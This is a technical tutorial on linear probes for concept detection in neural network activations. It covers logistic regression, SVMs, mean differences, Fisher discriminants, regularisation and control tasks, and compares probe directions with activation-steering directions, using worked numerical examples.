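# Linear probes as a baseline for concept detection, and how their directions compare with steering directions

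## Reading a concept from activations and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict whether the input contains a concept. This task is called concept detection, and the linear probe is its standard baseline. The concept can be anything for which someone can label examples, such as positive sentiment in a sentence or stripes in a photograph.

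Training a probe produces a vector of weights called the probe direction. Researchers often also add this vector to the network's activations while the network runs, to make the concept stronger or weaker in the output. This is called steering, and a vector used this way is a steering direction. The simplest alternative to the probe direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it.

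### Activations, layers and tokens

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list that a given layer outputs for a given input is called an activation, written h. Because the list has a fixed length, we can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. In a transformer, the usual design for such models, this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector the model assigns to the token before any layer has run. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back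 in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, so the activation above a word depends on the words before it as well as on the word itself. An activation's individual coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. To find a concept in the residual stream, researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all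 the coordinates, and do not expect to find the concept in a single coordinate.

### From labelled examples to labelled vectors

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built training data for a probe by filling the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or negative ones (horrible, hated), using 85 adjectives in all. They ran each sentence through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective's position in a chosen layer. Each sentence gave one vector, labeled positive or negative, and a probe trains only on such labeled vectors.

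The experimenter has to choose which layer and token to read. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their analysis once with the average over all the tokens of a text and once with the last token alone. The choice can be easier with image models, since many compress the whole picture into a single final vector.

Examples without the concept matter as much as examples with it. Language model activations are all offset from zero in roughly the same direction. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged the activations of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and found the vocabulary tokens closest to each average. The list was the same for all three, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average over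 general training text, the tokens closest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

The two groups of examples should also differ as little as possible apart from the concept. In ordinary text, positive and negative passages tend to differ in topic and wording too, and a direction fitted to them can reflect those differences. To address this, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of the same 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences, which made 3,536 texts in matched pairs.

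### One vector, three operations

A linear probe reads a concept from an activation vector h by computing a score, s = w·h + b, where w is the probe direction and b is a constant (the bias). The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, perpendicular to w. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the concept is present. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

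Writing a concept means replacing h with h + αv, where v is the steering direction and α the strength, and running the remaining layers on the altered activation. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. If the probe direction is used for steering, v = w. A third operation, removal by projection, deletes the component of h along the vector.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, b = −0.5, and the activation is h = (2, 1).

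| Operation | Formula | New activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | w·h + b | (2, 1), unchanged | 1.5, a probability of 0.82 |
| Writing, with α = −3 | h + αw | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.5 |
| Removal | h − (w·h)w | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.5 |

The push lowered the score by exactly 3, as it would for any starting activation, because w has length one. Evidence that steering works therefore has to come from what the network does next, not from a change in the probe's own score. Removal gives every input the same score, b, so this probe can no longer tell the examples apart.

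Values of the steering strength α are comparable only between vectors of equal length. Many researchers scale their vectors to length one, but others do not. For example, *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect when they are being steered, keeps each vector at the length of the raw difference of averages, so the same α can have a weak effect for one concept and a very strong one for another.

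### Measuring how well a direction reads

The usual measure of a reading is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, defines it by pairing every example that has the concept with every example that lacks it, and taking the share of pairs in which the example with the concept scores higher.

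Suppose that three positive reviews score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three negative reviews score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The first two positive reviews score higher than all three negative ones, and the third scores higher than two of them. The positive review therefore scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

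Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on where the boundary lies. With the boundary at zero, five of the six reviews fall on the correct side. Adding 3 to every score makes all six count as positive, which cuts accuracy to one half but leaves AUROC at 8/9 because the order has not changed. AUROC therefore measures the direction alone, without the bias b.

### Positive sentiment, read and written

Tigges and colleagues fitted several directions to their movie sentences and tried them on ordinary web text. They asked GPT-4 to label, in context, the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1 per cent of scores. The logistic-regression probe matched GPT-4's label for 89 per cent of these tokens and the mean difference for 80 per cent. These figures are rough, because the labels received only a cursory human check. In a smaller test of negation, the word "doubt" in a sentence such as "Don't doubt it" scored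 as negative in the first layer of GPT-2 small and as positive by the tenth. This change happened in all 27 examples along the probe direction. A word's score evidently reflects its use in the sentence, and later layers have more of that context than early ones.

To change the sentiment, they gave the same model the opening of an enthusiastic review and added negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer's residual stream while it generated a continuation. The continuations grew steadily more hostile as the strength increased and were extremely negative at a coefficient of −17. This was one prompt on one small model, and the researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range. They drew some confidence from the smoothness of the change, together with the results of a separate test in which they swapped the sentiment component between positive and negative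 inputs.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed even less data. They ran the model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a strength and added it to the activations of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The effect depends on the layer. For a weddings vector in GPT-2 XL, it grew up to layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90 per cent of the outputs mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

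Removing a direction also works for sentiment, at least with a well-chosen vector. Tigges and colleagues took movie reviews that a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, classified without error, and deleted a sentiment direction from its activations at every token and layer. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent, where chance is 50. Deleting random directions changed it by less than one per cent. However, they had found the sentiment direction by optimising its effect on the model's output, not by training a probe.

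### The linear representation hypothesis

All three operations are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If this is right, an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present, and adding more of a direction strengthens its concept.

The literature does not agree on what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction. Some definitions concern changing the model's representation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), following earlier work by Park and colleagues, defines a concept's direction as one that makes the concept more probable when added to the representation. Others concern reading the concept from the representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the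 claim that a model stores features as directions from the claim that a linear function can recover them, and shows that the two place different requirements on a model. A model could in principle store features as directions that only a nonlinear decoder could recover.

Considerable evidence supports the view that language models represent features as linear directions. Linear probes have found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and interventions along such directions have changed the corresponding behaviour. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also proves that, in a simplified model of language, learning to predict the next token leads to linear structure. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reviews the evidence on both sides, calls the strong form of this view, that every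 feature is a linear, universal and cleanly separate direction, "almost certainly false" for transformers. The review retains the weaker claim that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can fit them in if their directions are almost at right angles. This crowding is one source of trouble when changing a concept, because a push along one direction also moves the activation slightly along others.

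A single sentiment direction can miss much of how a positive text differs from a negative one. In three models, Du and colleagues computed the difference between the positive and negative versions of each event and averaged these differences into one direction. This direction closely matched averages over new events, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 (1 would mean identical directions). For an individual pair of texts, though, it accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference. A large remainder is expected, since two texts that differ in sentiment also differ in their words. But the remainder also had a pattern, and the researchers could use it alone to predict a text's tone and intended audience better than chance. So although texts share a sentiment direction, a formal complaint and a casual one differ from their positive counterparts in partly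 different ways.

### From probes to steering

Linear probes began purely as measuring instruments. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to predict the network's own output classes. They compared the probes to thermometers and made sure that training them could not alter the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Layers cannot add information about the picture, so the error must fall because deeper layers put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Another result in the paper was an early reason for caution: in a small digit-recognition network, the layers lowered the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent before the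 network had been trained.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained linear classifiers on concepts chosen by the user instead of the network's output classes. To study stripes, a user collects some striped images, perhaps as few as 30, along with random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. To test whether the network's "zebra" output is sensitive to stripes, they used a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activation moves a tiny distance along the CAV. The score is the share of zebra images for which that rate is positive. Because even random images yield some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and kept only concepts with consistent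 scores. The derivative already uses a vector fitted to detect a concept as a steering vector, but with an infinitely small step.

Methods that make larger changes to activations developed separately. Turner and colleagues trace them to work on image generators, in which researchers shifted activations along a "smile" direction, and to arithmetic on word vectors. In language models, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) altered activations during generation using a separate classifier, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. The two lines of research have since largely merged. Zaigrajew and colleagues treat steering in language models and concept removal in vision as one task and use "CAV" for the vectors in both.

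Reading a concept and changing it are different tasks, though both are described in terms of directions. Reading requires only a dot product between the activation and the direction. The effect of steering, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, depends on the starting activation and on everything the later layers compute. Tigges and colleagues also tested their directions in Pythia-1.4b by swapping the component along each one between reviews of opposite sentiment. The logistic-regression direction, which had read sentiment best in GPT-2 small, flipped the model's prediction in 16.8 per cent of cases, and the mean difference did so in 17.4 per cent. A direction trained for its effect on the output flipped 53.5 per cent, though it had read sentiment slightly less well than the probe, at 86 per cent. The reading and swapping results come from different models and can be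 compared only loosely, but they leave open whether a direction that is good for reading a concept is also good for changing it.

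## How each method fits a direction to labelled activations

The common ways of fitting a direction all start from n labelled activations. The label y is +1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without it. The signed score u = y(w·h + b) is positive when a probe classifies the example correctly, and it grows as the example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary.

### The mean difference

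The mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, requires no training because μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. Each of the n₁ examples with the concept has weight 1/n₁, and each of the n₀ examples without it has weight −1/n₀, regardless of how typical or extreme the example is. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that contrastive activation addition (CAA), a popular steering method, adds a vector in the same direction as Δμ to activations.

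Classifying with the mean difference also requires a threshold, usually the midpoint between the two averages, which gives b = −Δμ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the probabilities it assigns to the correct labels are as high as possible. Its loss on one example, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which works out to log(1 + e^(−u)). The full objective averages this over the examples and usually adds an L2 penalty on the length of w:

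L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−uᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

There is no formula for the minimum, so software approaches it in steps. But the gradient must be zero there, and that condition shows what the solution looks like:

w = (1/λn) Σᵢ eᵢ yᵢ hᵢ, where eᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(uᵢ)).

The probe direction is therefore a weighted sum of the training activations, like the mean difference, but with unequal weights. The weight eᵢ is the probability that the finished probe gives to the wrong label, so hard examples affect the direction far more than easy ones. An example with a signed score of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a misclassified one with a signed score of −1 has a weight of 0.73, about fifteen times as much.

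The penalty strength λ changes the direction of w as well as its length. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and the logistic probe's probabilities become almost the same for every example. If the two classes are equally large, every weight eᵢ approaches one half, so the weighted sum approaches the direction of the mean difference. The same limit holds for unequal classes if the bias b is unpenalised.

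Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) note in *Probing the Probes*, a study of concept directions in an image network, that an L2 penalty is equivalent in Bayesian terms to assuming beforehand that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They used neither penalty, reasoning that nobody knows how the activations that represent concepts are distributed.

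### The linear support vector machine

A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples. The distance from an activation to the boundary is |w·h + b|/‖w‖, and the margin is the distance to the nearest example. If some boundary separates the classes completely, the hard-margin SVM solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to uᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The nearest examples then have a signed score of 1 and lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest w that satisfies the constraints gives the widest margin.

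Where the classes overlap, no w satisfies all the constraints. The soft-margin SVM allows violations and charges for them through the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u):

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − uᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

An example with a signed score above 1 has no loss, and deleting it and refitting the SVM would give the same direction. The direction depends only on the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. It is again a weighted sum of activations, with weights between 0 and 1 in place of eᵢ.

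The table below compares the three methods at four signed scores. The mean difference values are for classes of equal size, with every weight scaled to 1.

| Signed score u | Cross-entropy loss | Weight, logistic regression | Hinge loss | Weight, SVM | Weight, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
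| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Logistic regression is a softer version of the SVM because an easy example's weight shrinks but never reaches zero. A heavy penalty brings both methods back to the mean difference. In an SVM with classes of equal size, a large λ makes w so short that every example falls inside the margin and gets a weight of 1, so w points along the mean difference.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which looks for a direction that separates true from false statements in language models, groups the linear SVM with the mean difference as "geometry-oriented" probes. It contrasts them with logistic regression, which maximises the probability of the labels. This grouping can mislead readers about how the direction is chosen, because the SVM depends only on examples near the boundary, while the mean difference depends on all examples equally. After fitting the SVM, the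 study uses Platt scaling to convert its scores to probabilities, which doesn't change the direction.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. It doesn't use labels, so on raw activations it finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as part of representation engineering, instead takes the leading principal component of differences between pairs of activations. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two inputs have in common. PCA normally subtracts the average before it looks for variation. If every difference runs from "without" to "with", that average is the mean difference, and this step removes the direction being sought. Mixing the order within pairs avoids the problem.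 A principal component also has no preferred sign, so labels are needed to decide which end means "more of the concept". Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, scale all their steering vectors to length one and orient them so that the projections correlate positively with the labels. The mean difference already has the correct sign.

### The discriminant direction

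The mean difference does not depend on how widely scores spread within each class. A direction with a large gap between the class averages can still be a poor detector if the examples of each class are scattered widely along it.

The within-class covariance Σ describes this scatter. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates among examples that share a label, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. When the two classes have different covariances, Σ is their average, weighted by class size. For a direction w, the gap between the average scores is w·Δμ and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936, maximises the ratio

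(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

The length of w cancels out of this ratio, so we can hold the gap w·Δμ fixed and make the variance as small as possible. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σw, must be parallel to the gradient of the gap, Δμ. Hence Σw is proportional to Δμ, and

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The discriminant direction matches the direction of the mean difference Δμ when activations vary equally in all directions within a class, or more generally when multiplying Δμ by the within-class covariance Σ changes only its length.

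Logistic regression arrives at the same direction under certain conditions. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with different averages but the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at h contains a quadratic term in h from each class. Because the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel, and what remains is

(Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant.

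The log odds of the concept are therefore a linear function of the activation, as logistic regression assumes. Given unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression recovers w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Under these assumptions, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain in the log odds, and logistic regression and the discriminant can give different directions.

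The SVM has no such formula to match. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) concludes that the SVM boundary generally differs from those of logistic regression and the discriminant when classes overlap, have unequal covariances or differ in size.

Some researchers use the discriminant as a probe without training a classifier. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark call a classifier based on the mean difference a mass-mean probe. For new data from the same distribution as the training data, they define a version that multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance. They note that this version coincides with linear discriminant analysis.

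### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The concept raises the first by 2 and does nothing to the second, so Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4:

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

Such data arise if the same disturbance, with variance 4, affects both coordinates, and each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 1. In a language model, the shared disturbance might be the text's length or topic.

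The inverse of Σ is (1/9)[[5, −4], [−4, 5]]. Multiplying it by Δμ gives (10/9, −8/9), so the discriminant direction is proportional to (5, −4). Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is 5/√41, or 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

To compare the two as detectors, assume again that both classes are normally distributed. Take one random example with the concept and one without. The difference between their scores has an average of w·Δμ and a variance of 2wᵀΣw, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

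AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity in brackets is the strictly standardised mean difference that gives the 2026 comparison its title, and under a shared covariance the discriminant direction maximises it.

| | Mean difference, (1, 0) | Discriminant, (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap w·Δμ | 2 | 10 |
| Within-class variance wᵀΣw | 5 | 45 |
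| Gap / √(2 × variance) | 0.632 | 1.054 |
| AUROC | 0.736 | 0.854 |

The discriminant gives the second coordinate almost as much weight as the first, even though the second has the same distribution in both classes and would have an AUROC of 0.5 on its own. If the direction is rescaled to (1, −0.8), the score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The second coordinate contains a copy of the shared disturbance, so this subtraction cancels most of the disturbance in the first and reduces the within-class variance from 5 to 1.8. The gap between the class means is still 2, because the concept does not affect the second coordinate.

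Subtracting the whole second coordinate would cancel the disturbance completely but add more of that coordinate's own noise, for a total variance of 2. A factor of 0.8 minimizes the total variance. Fitting a logistic probe to plenty of such data would give the same factor.

Marks and Tegmark illustrate a weakness of logistic regression with a case of this kind, in which truth lies along one direction and logistic regression returns a different one. The tilt away from Δμ improves detection, but it can be a weakness when someone adds the vector to activations, because it reflects the noise and not the concept.

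PCA does badly here. With classes of equal size, the leading component of the activations is about (0.75, 0.66), which is close to the direction of the shared disturbance and has an AUROC of only 0.64. But if the examples come in matched pairs that share the same disturbance, subtracting one member from the other removes it, and the leading component of the differences is (1, 0), the mean difference.

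### From the discriminant to the mean difference

In practice Σ is hard to estimate. With 4,000 dimensions it has about eight million distinct entries, and inverting a poor estimate magnifies its errors. The standard remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal before inverting:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. Sadeghi and Becker used this family to find out where between its two ends detection and steering each work best. When Σ has an inverse, a λ of zero gives the discriminant direction. As λ becomes very large, Σ hardly matters by comparison and w_λ approaches the mean difference. This λ is not the one in the logistic objective, although raising either one moves the direction towards Δμ.

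The effect of intermediate values of λ is easiest to see along the principal directions of Σ, the perpendicular axes along which within-class variation is uncorrelated. The component of w_λ along each axis is the component of Δμ divided by e + λ, where e is the variance along that axis. Axes with a variance well above λ lose most of their influence, while the components along axes with a variance well below λ are all divided by nearly the same amount.

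In the two-dimensional example, the axes are (1, 1), with variance 9, and (1, −1), with variance 1. The mean difference (2, 0) is the sum of these two vectors. At λ = 0, the formula divides the first vector by 9 and leaves the second unchanged, which again gives (10/9, −8/9). For any λ, the direction is proportional to (5 + λ, −4).

| λ | Direction | Cosine with Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −4) | 0.78 | 0.854 |
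| 1 | (6, −4) | 0.83 | 0.848 |
| 5 | (10, −4) | 0.93 | 0.810 |
| 50 | (55, −4) | 0.997 | 0.749 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.736 |

Detection gets steadily worse here as λ grows, but only because this example uses the true Σ. When Σ is estimated, a moderate λ can give better detection on new data than a very small one.

The effect of λ depends on how much the activations vary, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At their chosen layers, τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so the same raw λ would give nearly the mean difference in LLaMA and nearly the λ = 0 direction in Gemma. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and a perfectly round one with the same total variance get equal weight. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 5.

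### Fewer examples than dimensions

Researchers rarely have as many labelled examples as a language model's activations have dimensions. Hsu and colleagues, for instance, fit their steering vectors to 200 labelled prompts for most tasks, in models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Both the discriminant and logistic regression behave differently when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

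The discriminant uses the inverse of Σ, which no longer exists. Two hundred examples in two classes can vary around their class averages along at most 198 directions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, that leaves at least 3,802 directions along which the training examples have no within-class variation. As λ approaches zero, w_λ tends to the part of Δμ that lies in those directions, not to Fisher's discriminant. Along this limiting direction, all training examples in the same class have the same score. New examples in the same class will have different scores, since the lack of variation came from the small sample. The family therefore needs a λ well above zero.

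For logistic regression, the classes become linearly separable, meaning that some w and b classify every training example correctly. If the n activations are linearly independent, the equations w·hᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels, including random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on ResNet-50 activations for 148 object concepts, such as dogs and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each concept. All 148 training sets were linearly separable.

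Without a penalty, logistic regression has no solution on separable data. Once w and b classify every example correctly, doubling both doubles every signed score and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. For a single coordinate with one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² stops this growth and puts the minimum at w = 1.63 for λ = 0.1, 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 5.25 for λ = 0.001.

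With one coordinate, only the length of the weight vector is undetermined. But in many dimensions, infinitely many directions separate the training examples, and some generalise much better than others, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. The training labels alone don't determine which one a probe learns.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent settles it in a particular way. On separable data, the weights after t steps are

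w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows far more slowly than log t. The weights diverge, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, even though the objective contains no margin.

This happens because the weight eᵢ is approximately e^(−u) for an example with a large signed score u. If w has grown until the nearest example has a signed score of 10, an example twice as far from the boundary has a signed score of 20 and about 1/22,000 of the influence. Every example contributes at the start of training, but as w grows the imbalance increases until only the nearest examples contribute to each step. The direction is then a positive combination of the nearest examples, which characterises the hard-margin SVM.

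The limit does not depend on the starting point or, within bounds, on the step size, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses. But convergence is very slow. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction is typically proportional to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the distance. If training stops once the loss looks negligible, the probe may still be some way from the maximum-margin direction. Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed for the closely related exponential loss that more aggressive step sizes make the distance shrink faster, in proportion to log(t)/√t.

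Soudry and colleagues describe two further limits on the result. First, it holds for gradient descent, but an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Adam gave markedly different weights in their image network. Second, the theorem covers classifiers without a bias b. If a bias is added in the usual way, by appending a constant 1 to every activation, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the ordinary SVM minimises only ‖w‖². Activations with a large common offset may need a large b, so it is sensible to subtract the overall average before training.

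An explicit penalty gives the same limit whatever the optimiser. Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that the direction of the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. At any fixed λ above zero, the two directions generally differ. A logistic probe trained on a small data set can therefore lie anywhere on a path from the maximum-margin direction, at negligible λ, to the mean difference, at very large λ. The closed-form family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ starts from a different direction, so Sadeghi and Becker do not extend their findings about that family to trained probes.

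### How much the penalty matters in practice

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the choice of λ affects a logistic probe. Its method tries a range of penalties, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation examples, and refits the probe with it. The paper compares this method with the mean difference, with its threshold at the midpoint, and with a logistic probe whose λ is fixed at one over the number of training examples. That fixed value corresponds to the default in scikit-learn, the Python library that most such studies use. The tests cover six data sets and six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

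At the layer that did best in validation, the tuned probe averaged 86.6 per cent accuracy on test examples, the fixed-penalty probe 83.6 and the mean difference 82.7. The gap between the two probes is more than three times the gap between the fixed-penalty probe and the mean difference. On the Common data set, the mean difference beat the fixed-penalty probe in all six models. A comparison between logistic regression and the mean difference can therefore come out either way depending on whether the penalty is tuned, which is easy to overlook. Since these are accuracies and not AUROCs, part of the mean difference's shortfall may come from its threshold.

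Gao and colleagues then tested how much each direction depends on the training examples. They dropped a random fifth of the data and refitted, repeating this twenty times for each layer in 18 combinations of model and data set. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring sign. The median over the combinations, averaged across layers, was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty one. The mean difference was more stable than either on average, as expected of a method that spreads its weight over all the examples. At the most stable layer, the tuned probe and the mean difference were almost equally stable, and both median similarities round to 1.00.

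Standardising the activations before training also affects the direction. Gao and colleagues subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation sⱼ, so that a few coordinates with large variance do not dominate the penalty. After training, they divide each weight by sⱼ to return to the original space. With a very heavy penalty, the probe's direction then approaches that of a vector with entries Δμⱼ/sⱼ² rather than the mean difference. This vector is a partial version of the discriminant, because it corrects for the variance of each coordinate but not for correlations between coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, it would still point along (1, 0), since only the correlation makes the second coordinate useful.

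## What a probe's accuracy shows about a concept

Suppose a probe classifies 90 per cent of held-out examples correctly, where guessing would give 50. A linear function of the activations at this layer and token can then predict the label for new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The direction may still not represent the concept or work on other data, and the network may not use the information.

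Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent is neither high nor low by itself. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or of a probe trained on simpler inputs such as fixed word vectors. They also train probes on networks with random weights, and these probes often do surprisingly well because even a random network passes on information about its input. Low accuracy from a linear probe doesn't show that the label is absent, since it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read.

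### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A network's activations may preserve almost everything about its input. If they do, a flexible probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from them, even one that is irrelevant to the network's own task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word in a set of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

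They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real task. But the large hidden-layer probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is much more selective, although its 71.2 per cent accuracy on random labels still shows a lot of memorising.

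Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that this may explain its small lead in accuracy.

Later work disputes what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on the control task comes from the probe alone. The objection is fair because a probe that memorises labels by word must first read the word from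 the activation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

Control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear what to randomise for a property of a whole text. One option is to shuffle the labels within groups that share an obvious cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. It therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real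 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

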